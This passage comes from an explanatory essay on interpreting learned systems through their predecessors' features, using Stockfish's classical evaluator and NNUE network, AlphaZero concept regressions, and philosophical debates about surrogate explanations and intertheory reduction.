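# Explaining opaque learned systems through the features of their interpretable predecessors

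## From hand-written rules to learned evaluators: the chess case and the basic terms

Many computer systems that once followed hand-written rules, including chess programs, machine translation and insurance pricing, now use models that learned their behaviour from data. The learned system usually performs better but is harder to understand, because its behaviour comes from many numerical weights, none of which has a name. The older system computed quantities that its builders had named and could explain, so one way to explain the newer system is to describe it in terms of those quantities. How much of the newer system such a description captures is an open question and varies from case to case.

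Chess is an unusually clear case because for about three years one program, Stockfish, contained both a hand-written evaluator and a neural network, so anyone could run the two on the same position and compare them. Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine that leads most independent rating lists. It used to score a position by adding up thirteen named terms, and a user could print all of them with one command. A neural network took over most of the scoring in 2020 and now does all of it. The hand-written evaluator is the *predecessor*, an earlier system for the same task whose workings people can read or have already studied well. The network is the *successor*, the newer and usually stronger system that replaces it and needs explaining.

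### What the old evaluator computed

A chess engine chooses its moves using a search and an evaluation function. The search plays out possible continuations but cannot follow them all to the end of the game. Where it stops, the evaluation function gives the position a number that measures how good it is for one side. The search then works backwards from these numbers, assuming each side picks its best continuation. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips branches that cannot change the result. The engine calls the evaluation function an enormous number of times for each move, so the function has to be fast as well as accurate.

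Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, write Stockfish's classical evaluation as a plain sum,

E(s) = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c₁₃(s),

where s is the position and each c computes one chess concept by a rule that experts wrote and then tuned in test games. Each of these terms is a *predecessor feature*, a quantity that the predecessor computes by a known rule. Most have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends the two according to how much material is left on the board.

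The table below lists the terms with the values that Stockfish printed for a sample position in June 2021. The values come from *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), a page on Next Chess Move, which tests each development version of the engine and reproduces the developers' notes. Each value is White's score minus Black's, in pawns. In this position, Black has six pawns and White has five, and their other pieces are the same.

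| Term | What it measures | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Value of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stand on | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, above all the pair of bishops | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | Weaknesses such as isolated or doubled pawns | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Knights | Placement, for example on a protected outpost | −0.08 | −0.07 |
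| Bishops | Placement, and pawns that get in the bishop's way | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Rooks | Open files, and rooks shut in by their own king | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | Exposure to pins and discovered attacks | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Mobility | Number of safe squares the pieces can move to | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| King safety | Shelter around the king and the force attacking it | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | Attacks on weak or undefended pieces | −0.46 | −0.59 |
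| Passed pawns | Prospects of pawns that no enemy pawn can stop | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | Safe squares in the centre, behind one's own pawns | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | Correction for how hard the lead is to convert | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Total | | −1.03 | −2.14 |

A club player can follow this evaluation. White's pieces are more active, but Black has the extra pawn, the better passed pawns and more threats. After blending and rounding, the score comes to −1.00, about a pawn in Black's favour.

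The rules behind the table are much more intricate than the table. To score king safety, Stockfish's 2022 source code first counts the enemy pieces that attack squares near the king and multiplies that count by the sum of their weights (76 for a knight, 46 for a bishop, 45 for a rook, 14 for a queen). It adds 183 points for each weakly defended square in that zone and several hundred more for each type of piece that can give a safe check on the next move. It subtracts 873 if the enemy has no queen, then makes several smaller adjustments. If the resulting danger figure exceeds 100, the program squares it and divides by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty, so doubling the danger quadruples the penalty.

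The program computes the winnable term last, from the running total of the other terms, and uses it to shrink leads that are hard to convert, such as those in endgames where the two sides' bishops move on squares of opposite colours. The evaluation is therefore a simple sum only at the top level. It counts as readable because a person can trace every number in it to a rule. The name "king safety" in Stockfish therefore refers to one particular formula, and a network could score positions with exposed kings very well without computing that formula or anything close to it.

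### The network, and the end of the old code

The successor is called NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu designed it for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and other programmers adapted it for Stockfish. Each of its original inputs is a yes-or-no fact of the form "a piece of this type stands on this square while the king stands on that one". None of them measures mobility, threats or king safety. For Stockfish 14, the Chess Programming Wiki gives 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 such inputs from each side's point of view. Nearly all of them are off in any one position, and a typical move switches only a few, so the program can update the first layer of the network instead of recomputing it. Pálsson and Björnsson describe eight small alternative stacks of layers that follow the first layer. The program picks one according to the number of pieces on the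 board. A shortcut also carries a rough material score straight from the inputs to the output.

The developers merged the network into Stockfish on 6 August 2020. They measured the gain in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points. In the main test in Stockfish's announcement, the version with the network played 60,000 fast games against the version without it. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63 percent, or a gain of about 93 Elo. A second test, with longer games and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89 Elo, and the announcement summarized the gain as more than 80.

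The developers kept the classical evaluator because it was faster, and a rough answer is enough when one side is a rook ahead. On the day of the merger, they restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material and left the lopsided ones to the classical evaluator (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*, 2020). Later versions kept this division but used the classical evaluator for fewer positions, and nobody developed its terms any further.

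In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written terms. (The project's documentation says August, but Soszynski and de Groot (2023) were already discussing the missing option on 14 July in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*.) Their note, preserved in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, explains that the classical code made up roughly a quarter of the program and was used only to score positions that were nearly decided. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo. The loss was small because the engine rarely used the old evaluator by then, not because the old evaluator was nearly as good as the network. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, puts the classical evaluation about 250 Elo below the network, which corresponds to a score of about 19 percent against it. Stockfish 16.1,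 in 2024, was the first release without the hand-written terms.

Most of what the engine's "eval" command used to print went with them. In the June 2021 version, the command showed the table of thirteen terms and, underneath, the network's score for the same position. The network gave the sample position +1.54, a clear advantage for White, while the classical terms had Black ahead. The command could split the network's score into a material part and a "positional" part. The material part was −0.57 from White's side, so both evaluators gave Black the advantage in material. The positional part was +2.12, and the command did not break it down further. The command also estimated each piece's value to the network by taking it off the board and scoring the position again. White's queen came to 12.4 pawns and Black's to 5.04. These figures are informative, but they do not explain why White stands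 better. A developer chose this one position to illustrate a change in the display, so it does not show how often the evaluators disagree.

Stockfish's more recent source code prints the network's score and the engine's final score, but not a classical score. Some users objected, including the developer of ShashChess, an engine derived from Stockfish, who complained on the forum that the project did not care about giving human players a tool for improving. syzygy and Corbit (2023) replied, in effect, that anyone who wanted the old evaluator could keep it in a modified copy of the program. Old versions of Stockfish still run, so the classical terms remain available for any position. But no current release contains them, so a person who wants to describe today's network in those terms has to run an old version as well as the current one and match up their outputs.

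According to the note on the removal, the developers had kept the old code partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but this "did not materialize". A related idea did work two years later. In November 2025, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), the project gave the network "threat inputs", which mark pairs of pieces where the first attacks the square of the second. Stockfish 18 was the first release to include them, and Stockfish 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. These inputs differ from the classical threats term, which gave each kind of attack a fixed, hand-tuned bonus. The new inputs record only that an attack exists, and training determines its value.

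### What the successor learned from

If a successor's scores rise and fall with one of the predecessor's features, the right interpretation depends on how the successor arrived at its scores.

A learned evaluator may have been trained independently of any hand-written one. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, trained by playing against itself. Its network learned to predict the results of those games and to propose moves, without a hand-written evaluation to learn from. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that uses the same approach. If such a network turns out to track something like Stockfish's material count, two procedures with separate origins have arrived at a similar quantity, which is some evidence that the quantity matters in chess.

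Or it may have learned from the predecessor itself, as the first NNUE networks for chess appear to have done. The instructions in the forum thread *Stockfish NN release (NNUE)* start with generating training data "with the original Stockfish evaluation function", and the sample command asks for ten million positions at a search depth of 8. The guide in *Stockfish NNUE*, a repository holding a port of the network to Stockfish 11, likewise uses a program labelled "original-eval". Raphexon (2020) explained in the forum thread that a user could then load the new network and generate data with it for further rounds. These are general instructions, and the August 2020 announcement doesn't name the evaluator used for the first default network. It mentions only evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Still, the instructions make it likely that this network learned from the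 classical evaluation, either directly or through earlier networks.

The network could outplay the old evaluator whose scores it was trained on because those scores came from a search. It learned to predict, from the current position alone, the score the evaluator would produce after searching several moves ahead.

Training a network on the classical evaluator's scores changes what agreement between the two can show. If the classical king-safety formula overrates a certain kind of queen attack by half a pawn, and a search to depth 8 rarely exposes the mistake, a network trained on those scores will tend to overrate the same attack. A comparison would then find that the two evaluators agree, and the old term would help predict the network's output. But the agreement would not be evidence that the term is right about chess, or that another strong evaluator would contain it, because the network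 was trained to match the old scores. Disagreement is more informative here than it would be with AlphaZero, since the network has moved away from the old scores despite that training.

The lineage also changes over time. In June 2021, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish's newest network had been trained on Leela's data, and for Stockfish 19 the developers used a Leela network to rescore all the training positions. Networks from before and after mid-2021 are therefore related differently to the classical evaluator, although they share a name and a general design. Pálsson and Björnsson studied version 14.1, which came after this change.

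Finally, a successor may work in combination with its predecessor, as in the Stockfish versions from 2020 to 2023. Some of the agreement between the engine's scores and the classical terms is then built in. In lopsided positions the engine based its final score on the classical score, so a study of final scores there would find that the old terms explain them almost perfectly. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200814-1439* (2020) also records a change that brought the size of the network's scores closer to the classical ones, because the engine was mixing the two. The remedy is to compare the classical terms with the network's own output. In the sample position, the classical terms gave −1.00, the network gave +1.54, and the engine's final score was +2.38.

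### Three methods and their vocabulary

The simplest way to use predecessor features is *output regression*, which fits the successor's outputs as a function, usually a weighted sum, of those features. In chess, it finds the thirteen weights that bring the sum of the classical terms closest to the network's scores over many positions. The usual measure of fit is *r²*, the share of variance in a quantity that the fitted model accounts for. An r² of 1 would mean that the terms reproduce every network score exactly, and 0 that they do no better than always predicting the average score. Pálsson and Björnsson got less than 0.5. The *residual* is the successor's output minus the fitted value. If the weighted terms give −0.4 for a position and the network gives +1.5, the residual is 1.9 pawns.

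Unlike output regression, which uses only the network's output, a *probe* is a simple model trained to read a given feature from the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Someone might record the first layer's activations for 100,000 positions and test whether a weighted sum of them recovers the classical mobility score, as Pálsson and Björnsson did for each of the classical terms. Either method can succeed where the other fails. For example, a probe may find a quantity that regression misses because the network gives it little weight in the final score.

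The third method replaces the network with a model a person can read. *Distillation* means training one model on another model's outputs instead of on the original outcomes, for example on an engine's scores for positions instead of on who went on to win. The first NNUE networks probably began as distillations of the classical evaluator and its search. Explanation reverses the direction by training a readable model, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the successor network's outputs. A surrogate might be a short decision tree that checks material first and passed pawns second. A weighted sum of classical terms is also a surrogate, so output regression and distillation overlap, but distillation allows more choice in the readable model's form and inputs.

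*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the successor's, whether or not those outputs are correct. If the network scores a drawn endgame as winning and the surrogate does too, the surrogate is faithful on that position even though its score is wrong.

*Completeness* is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that a model captures. Suppose guessing the average result of a game gives an error of 10, the best possible prediction from the position gives an error of 4, and a prediction from the thirteen terms gives an error of 7. The terms reduce the error by 3 out of a possible 6, so their completeness is one half.

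## What it takes for an old system to explain a new one

An old system can provide a vocabulary for describing a new system's inputs, a prediction of its outputs, an account of how it reaches them, and a baseline for comparison. People call all four "explanations", but they require quite different evidence.

Using the old system as a vocabulary requires the least, because its rules only have to be defined for each new input. Stockfish's classical terms can describe any legal chess position. If the mobility formula gives White an advantage of 0.83, White has that advantage as the formula defines it, even if the network does not use mobility at all.

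To predict a new system's behavior, the old features must give numbers close to its outputs over a stated population of inputs, including inputs not used in the fitting. The new system need not use those features itself. Suppose that in ordinary chess games the side with more space usually has the more mobile pieces too, and that a network responds only to mobility. A regression on space alone would predict the network's scores fairly well in those games, but it would fail on positions composed so that the cramped side had the more mobile pieces. Such a prediction holds on new inputs only if the correlations behind it also hold there. A rule based on the last few words may predict a language model's choice of the next word in the same limited sense.

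An account of how the successor works has to meet two further conditions. First, changing the quantity it names, and nothing else, must change the output by the amount the account implies. Second, something inside the successor must correspond to that quantity and transmit its effect to the output. An experimenter can test the first condition by changing the inputs, but testing the second requires changing the network's internal activations. Even the first test is difficult in chess, because nobody can change mobility alone. Moving a bishop to a longer diagonal also changes the threats, the bishop's placement and perhaps the safety of a king, so the experimenter needs many pairs of positions in which these side effects differ.

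An old system can serve as a baseline if it does the same task as the new one and both are scored in the same way. The classical evaluator's deficit of about 250 Elo would be just as informative if the two evaluators had nothing in common internally. The deficit depends on the test conditions and might differ under other time limits. It measures how much improvement there is to explain, but doesn't show where the improvement comes from.

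### Two evaluators that agree, and a refused loan

Suppose evaluator A adds up the pieces at their textbook values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and subtracts Black's total from White's. Evaluator B looks up its answer in a table with an entry for every possible position, and each entry equals A's answer for that position.

A's rule predicts B perfectly. It also correctly predicts how B's score would change if the position changed. For example, the score would fall by 3 if White lost a knight. But nothing in B counts pieces, and the rule fails to predict what happens when someone changes B itself. Raising the value of a knight to 3.25 takes one edit in A and a vast number in B. A corrupted entry in B makes the score of just one position wrong, which no single error in A's piece values would do.

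So two systems can agree on every possible input and still work differently. A player who wants to know why B prefers one position to another can safely think of B as counting pieces, but that description would mislead a programmer who has to repair B. If somebody filled the table by running A, the rule also explains how B's entries came to be what they are. Something similar is probably true of the first NNUE networks for chess, which seem to have learned from classical scores.

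Suppose a bank replaces an old scorecard with a learned model. The scorecard gave points for income, length of employment and a clean repayment record. The new model refuses an applicant, and the bank cannot easily tell why. The bank runs the old scorecard, finds that the applicant did worst on income, and gives low income as the reason for the refusal.

Even if the applicant's income is low and the scorecard agrees with the new model on 95 applicants in 100, income may not be the reason for the refusal. The model may have responded to a recent run of cash withdrawals, which the scorecard did not use. In that case, an applicant who finds a better-paid job and applies again will be refused again. The bank could have checked by raising the income figure, leaving the rest of the application unchanged and running the new model again.

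The philosopher Will Fleisher discusses almost the same case in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Fleisher argues that if a lender tells an applicant that low income was the reason for a decision, the lender fails to respect the applicant's right to an explanation unless low income actually drove the decision.

But the applicant only needs to know how the decision depends on the application, not how the model works internally. If the scorecard and the model agreed on every possible application, as A and B agree on every position, the advice to earn more would be sound even though the two computed their answers differently. A high rate of agreement on past applicants is not enough to show how the decision depends on the application, because past applicants with low incomes may also have tended to make cash withdrawals.

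### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean roughly a surrogate, which is a second model built to imitate the black box.

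Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Any explanation used alongside the original must therefore be unfaithful somewhere. Users who cannot tell where it is wrong cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either. Rudin concludes that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead, since equally accurate ones usually exist.

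The claim that a fully faithful explanation would equal the model is true of the model's outputs but not of how it computes them. One evaluator can match another on every position and still be a different program. Even so, anyone who had the matching evaluator could discard the original. For the same reason, a predecessor's features cannot completely account for a stronger successor. If some reweighting of Stockfish's thirteen terms had reproduced the network's scores exactly, the developers could have gained the network's judgment by changing the weights. But this argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A probe that recovers the mobility score from a network's first layer does not imitate the network's output, so it can be entirely correct without making the network redundant.

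An unfaithful explanation is wrong somewhere, but the harm depends on where, by how much, and whether anyone can tell. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the original model 90 percent of the time and is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time. These errors are fairly easy to catch, because anyone with access to the original can run both models on the case at hand and see whether they agree. Rudin regards a different error as more important. An explanation can use completely different features from the original and still give almost the same outputs, so comparing outputs will not reveal the error.

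Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to the fit even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If the scores vary nonlinearly with age, a linear model leaves errors, and a variable correlated with age, such as race, can absorb some of them. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, describes this as a general hazard of correlated variables, but also says that explanations are sometimes useful, for example when one reveals that a network relied on the wrong part of an image.

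Chess terms carry the same risk. A regression might give king safety a large weight because exposed kings tend to occur alongside another weakness that the network detects but the classical terms do not measure. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and that name is accurate for an output regression that nobody has tested further.

The remaining claim is that an equally good readable model usually exists. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, readable models performed just as well. Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. Many different models usually come close to the best accuracy on a finite set of data.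 Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model.

These examples all use tables of variables that already mean something to people, unlike a chess position. Experts tuned Stockfish's classical terms for years, and the network still outperformed those terms. A readable evaluator as strong as the network may still be possible, but the best-developed candidate was weaker. Fleisher notes that many developers see a similar advantage for deep networks in translation and image recognition. Rudin's counterexample from image recognition is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, and it is about as accurate as the networks it derives from. The comparison is readable, but it takes place in a final layer on top of an ordinary deep network.

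Rudin's proposed rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes uses where a readable model performs equally well, so it does not cover a successor that clearly outperforms every readable alternative. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This would use the old system as a baseline without requiring an explanation of the new one.

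### The reply from idealisation

Scientists routinely explain things with models they know to be false. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) cites this practice in reply to Rudin, arguing that science has not required strict fidelity to the truth, so the task is to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Fleisher develops the reply in detail, restating Rudin's objection as three claims: explanation models compute a different function from the original model, they reproduce its outputs imperfectly, and a model with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two claims and rejects the third.

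His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its quantity n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The theory behind it treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. Real molecules do take up space and attract one another, but the law is nearly right within a known range of conditions. The user also learns something true from it, that the attraction between molecules makes too little difference in this range to be worth calculating.

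Fleisher argues that LIME, a widely used explanation method, idealises in the same way. To explain one decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black box on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, even though the linear model works nothing like the classifier.

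This refutes the claim that an unfaithful model can never explain. A particular model may still fail to explain, and Fleisher concedes that LIME and rival methods often disagree about which features mattered. Physicists know where the gas law breaks down and have a more accurate equation to use there, an advantage that many surrogates lack. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the range over which a surrogate is fitted can matter. The researchers trained a neural network to separate two crescents of points, picked one point, and fitted simple linear classifiers to the network's decisions inside circles of various sizes around it. The coefficient of the first coordinate was positive in the widest circle but negative in smaller ones. A reader who knew the coefficient but not the size of the circle could not tell which way the feature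 pushed the decision.

Fleisher's defence also fits LIME better than it fits output regression. On his account, an explanation gives information about causal patterns, and one thing causes another if changing the first, with other things held fixed, changes the second. LIME at least alters inputs and records what happens. A regression of network scores on classical terms over a database of games alters no inputs and shows only which terms accompany high scores in the positions that players happened to reach. For the defence to apply, someone would have to follow the regression with tests on altered positions.

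Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, are more cautious than Fleisher. They compare simplified models to a "do it yourself kit" because a trained user can ask such a model what-if questions and build explanations from the answers. But they consider handing over the model an awkward way to explain a decision. The same seems true of giving thirteen fitted weights to a chess coach, who could use them to work out roughly how a change in the pawns should affect the score.

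For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would probably answer that the comparison with science leaves out the person affected. An engineer who gets a poor prediction by applying the ideal gas law outside its range can switch equations, but a defendant whose case is among the 10 percent that the explanation gets wrong gains nothing from its success with the other 90 percent. A court can also replace its risk score with a list of three rules, whereas nobody can replace a real gas with an ideal one. Fleisher concedes much of this by requiring that a lender's stated reasons be true. Rudin's answer is weaker where no readable model is as accurate, because the choice is then between making more wrong decisions and explaining decisions imperfectly.

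### What the philosophy of successive theories adds

Philosophers of science have long asked how a superseded theory relates to the one that replaced it. Ernest Nagel's account, from *The Structure of Science* (1961), is the usual starting point. One theory reduces to another, in Nagel's sense, if its laws follow from the other's with the help of bridge laws, which connect terms that only one of the theories uses. The gas law is again a convenient example. For N molecules of mass m moving at various speeds v, mechanics gives

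PV = (2/3) N ⟨½mv²⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average. Temperature does not appear. The bridge law ⟨½mv²⟩ = (3/2)kT, in which k is Boltzmann's constant, equates average kinetic energy with a multiple of temperature. Substituting it gives PV = NkT, which is the gas law in other units.

A probe resembles a bridge law because it links a predecessor's term, such as mobility, to a quantity inside the successor. But a bridge law is only one part of a reduction, and a reduction in Nagel's sense uses the new theory to explain the old one. In chess, such a reduction would use what the network computes to explain why counting safe squares used to be a good guide, without explaining the network itself.

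Physicists use "reduce" the other way round, saying that the newer theory reduces to the older one in some limit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* points out. Einstein's formula for momentum, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), approaches Newton's mv as the speed v becomes small compared with the speed of light c. At 1 percent of the speed of light the two differ by about 0.005 percent, and at 90 percent Einstein's value is more than twice Newton's. Niels Bohr's correspondence principle guided the building of quantum theory by requiring its results to approach the classical ones where classical physics was known to work. The philosopher Crowther argues that a relation weaker than reduction can serve most of the purposes that reduction serves in science, so a chess analogue would not need a full derivation.

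Explaining the network through the classical evaluator would require a class of positions, defined in advance, where the network's score approaches the classical one. Stockfish's developers used to leave lopsided positions to the classical evaluator, but they did so for speed, which is not evidence that the two scores converged there.

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend both objected that words change their meaning between theories. Mass is conserved in Newton's theory but can turn into energy in Einstein's, and a derivation that connects the two may obscure this difference because both use the same word. Similarly, in chess, Stockfish printed "material" scores for both the network and the classical terms, but calculated them differently. The network's value for a queen could differ widely between the two sides in the same position, while a textbook value is the same for both. The problem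 is milder than in physics because the old formulas still run on the same positions, so writers can make the meaning clear by saying "the classical mobility score" instead of "mobility".

Alisa Bokulich, a philosopher of physics, defends using old theories to explain phenomena that belong to new ones. Bokulich (2010), in *Can classical structures explain quantum phenomena?*, begins from Robert Batterman's argument that in the border region between two theories, the more fundamental one often cannot explain what happens without the other. One of the main examples, which *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations* describes in detail, is a ball moving without friction in a stadium-shaped enclosure, two half-circles joined by straight sides. From most starting points, the ball's path is chaotic and eventually covers the floor evenly. A few special starts produce a repeating path shaped like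 a rectangle, a V or a bow tie. A quantum particle in the same enclosure follows no path and has only a probability of being found in each place. In some states, however, that probability is concentrated along the repeating classical paths, in patterns that physicists call scars. If the shape of the enclosure changes, the classical paths change in predictable ways and the scars change with them.

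Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, argues that such a model can explain a phenomenon even though its paths do not exist. It can do so because it captures how the phenomenon depends on the conditions, and so supports correct inferences about what would have happened under other conditions. Oceanographers explain the tides by a gravitational force, and Bokulich sees no reason to deny that this is an explanation, although general relativity replaces that force with curved spacetime. She makes an exception when an explanation is meant to find out what exists, in which case the representation has to be at least somewhat accurate.

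This settles much of the puzzle about evaluators A and B. On Bokulich's account, a classical term could help explain a network's scores even if the network doesn't compute it, provided the term correctly answered what-if questions over a stated range of positions. Those answers are not enough to establish what the network contains, just as similar answers in physics are not enough to establish what exists.

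Her critics doubt that the standard is strict enough. *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations* objects that any model displays some pattern of dependence, including Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Bokulich's account must then rely on another of her conditions, a justification that states where the model applies. For the scars, Martin Gutzwiller's theory provides this by approximating the density of quantum states from the repeating classical paths. Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, sees a tension here, because it is hard to see how the classical paths explain anything independently if they need quantum mechanics to justify them. Nguyen (2021) maintains that explaining an aspect of a system requires representing that aspect accurately. According to Zorzato (2023), in *Fiction and Reality*, Nguyen allows that fictional models can answer why something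 happens, but doubts that they can answer why the dependence they rely on holds.

The comparison with networks fails at this justification. A successor theory in physics has its own laws, which are short enough to reason with. Gutzwiller could use them to connect the quantum states to classical paths, and anyone can use them to calculate the error in Newton's momentum at a given speed. A trained network has an exact formula too, but it consists of a very large number of weights and doesn't come with general laws from which someone could work out when mobility will matter. Nagel's derivation therefore has no premises, and there is no counterpart to v/c that would show in advance where the old terms fail.

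The justification has to come from experiment, which Bokulich's account permits. Zorzato describes a case from the 1980s, when physicists at Bielefeld were studying hydrogen in a strong magnetic field, whose spectrum showed an irregular pattern of lines. When they converted the pattern from energies to times, they found that the lines corresponded to loops an electron would travel, out from the proton and back, if it obeyed classical mechanics. A theory that justified the match came later. Networks are much easier to experiment on than atoms, since a researcher can run a network on any position, read every activation and change them one at a time. But the results hold only for the network and the range of positions tested, and developers who retrain the network have to repeat the experiments.

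## Fitting the new system's outputs to the old system's features

Output regression is the least demanding experiment of this kind, because it needs only the successor's outputs and a program that computes the old features. In chess, a researcher chooses a population of positions, such as those from master games, and draws a large sample without duplicates. An old version of Stockfish computes the thirteen classical terms for each position, and the network computes a score. The researcher turns the search off so that the score comes from the network alone.

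The next step is to set part of the sample aside and fit a linear model to the rest,

ŷ(s) = b + w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + w₁₃c₁₃(s),

where ŷ(s) is the predicted network score for position s, b is a constant and each w is the weight on one term. Ordinary least squares picks the values of b and the weights that make Σ(y − ŷ)² as small as possible, where y is the score the network actually gave. The researcher then measures the fit on the positions set aside,

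r² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average network score. Testing on fresh positions guards against weights that match accidents of the sample. With thirteen weights and 100,000 positions this danger is slight, but it grows with the number of features. All the positions from one game should also go on the same side of the split, because neighbouring positions are nearly copies of each other.

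Each weight gives the change in the predicted score when one term rises by a pawn and the others stay the same. In the classical evaluator all thirteen weights are exactly 1, because the developers built each term's importance into its scale. According to *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, the material term can reach tens of pawns, king safety and passed pawns can reach a few pawns, and the others are usually smaller. Terms with equal weights can therefore differ in influence, so to compare influence a researcher can first divide each term by its standard deviation.

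### AlphaZero's evaluation over the course of training

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted AlphaZero's evaluation at many points during its training, to see which old features came to predict it and when. One of the network's outputs, v, estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A plain weighted sum can stray outside that range, so the researchers passed it through a hyperbolic tangent:

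v̂(s) = tanh(b + w₁c₁(s) + … + wₙcₙ(s)).

The hyperbolic tangent maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. It turns 0.5 into 0.46, 1 into 0.76 and 3 into 0.995, so a second extra rook raises the predicted result by much less than the first. AlphaZero also applies this function as the last step in calculating v.

To choose the weights, the researchers minimised the average absolute error, (1/N) Σ|v̂ − v|, or *L1 loss*, instead of the squared error, or *L2 loss*. In the longer first version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), they report that minimising the squared error systematically underestimated the weights of the pieces. They do not say why, but one likely cause is positions where the piece count misleads. Suppose White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture. A model that counts pieces puts White far ahead, while the network may treat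 the position as level. An error three times as large counts three times as much in L1 loss but nine times as much in L2 loss, so a small number of such positions can pull the queen's weight down more when the error is squared.

The sample was 100,000 positions from human games, with another 30,000 for testing. The first fit used five features, the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and excluded positions where all five were zero. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gave piece values in pawns. After 128,000 of the million training steps, these values were close to the conventional ones. An earlier DeepMind analysis of AlphaZero (2020) also worked from piece counts. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives its values as 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. AlphaZero trained without human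 games or a hand-written evaluation, so the agreement independently supports the textbook values.

For the second fit, the researchers used six terms from Stockfish 8, the 2016 version that AlphaZero played against in its published matches: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation and averaged the results over three training runs. At the start of training, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space did after 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000, and they did not grow much until about 32,000. The weight for imbalance rose slightly at 32,000 steps and soon fell back to about zero.

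Evidence from the games supports most of this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing any of the measurements. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the version from 16,000, and Kramnik thought the weaker version was losing because it misjudged material. He thought the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps differed mainly in how they handled king safety.

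The evidence on space is less clear. The 2021 version of the paper describes it as a term with a low weight that emerged late, while the 2022 version lists its weight among the first to differ from zero. Both could be right, because a weight can be reliably above zero and still small. Neither the curves nor the main text of the 2022 paper shows how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six terms explain together. A growing weight on king safety shows that the term became a more useful predictor, but the six terms might still miss most of what the network had learned.

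### Stockfish 14.1: less than half of the variance

Pálsson and Björnsson measured the overall fit for the network in Stockfish 14.1, then the latest release. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset that Leela Chess Zero had generated, and recorded the classical terms, the classical score and the network's score for each. They ran the same least-squares regression on both scores.

For the classical score, r² was 0.999. This was expected, because the classical score is almost exactly the sum of the terms, but it confirms that the procedure worked. For the network's score, r² was 0.497, so the fitted model's typical error was about 71 percent of the error from giving every position the average score (the square root of 1 − 0.497 is 0.71). That is a modest improvement for a player who wants to know why the network scores a particular position highly.

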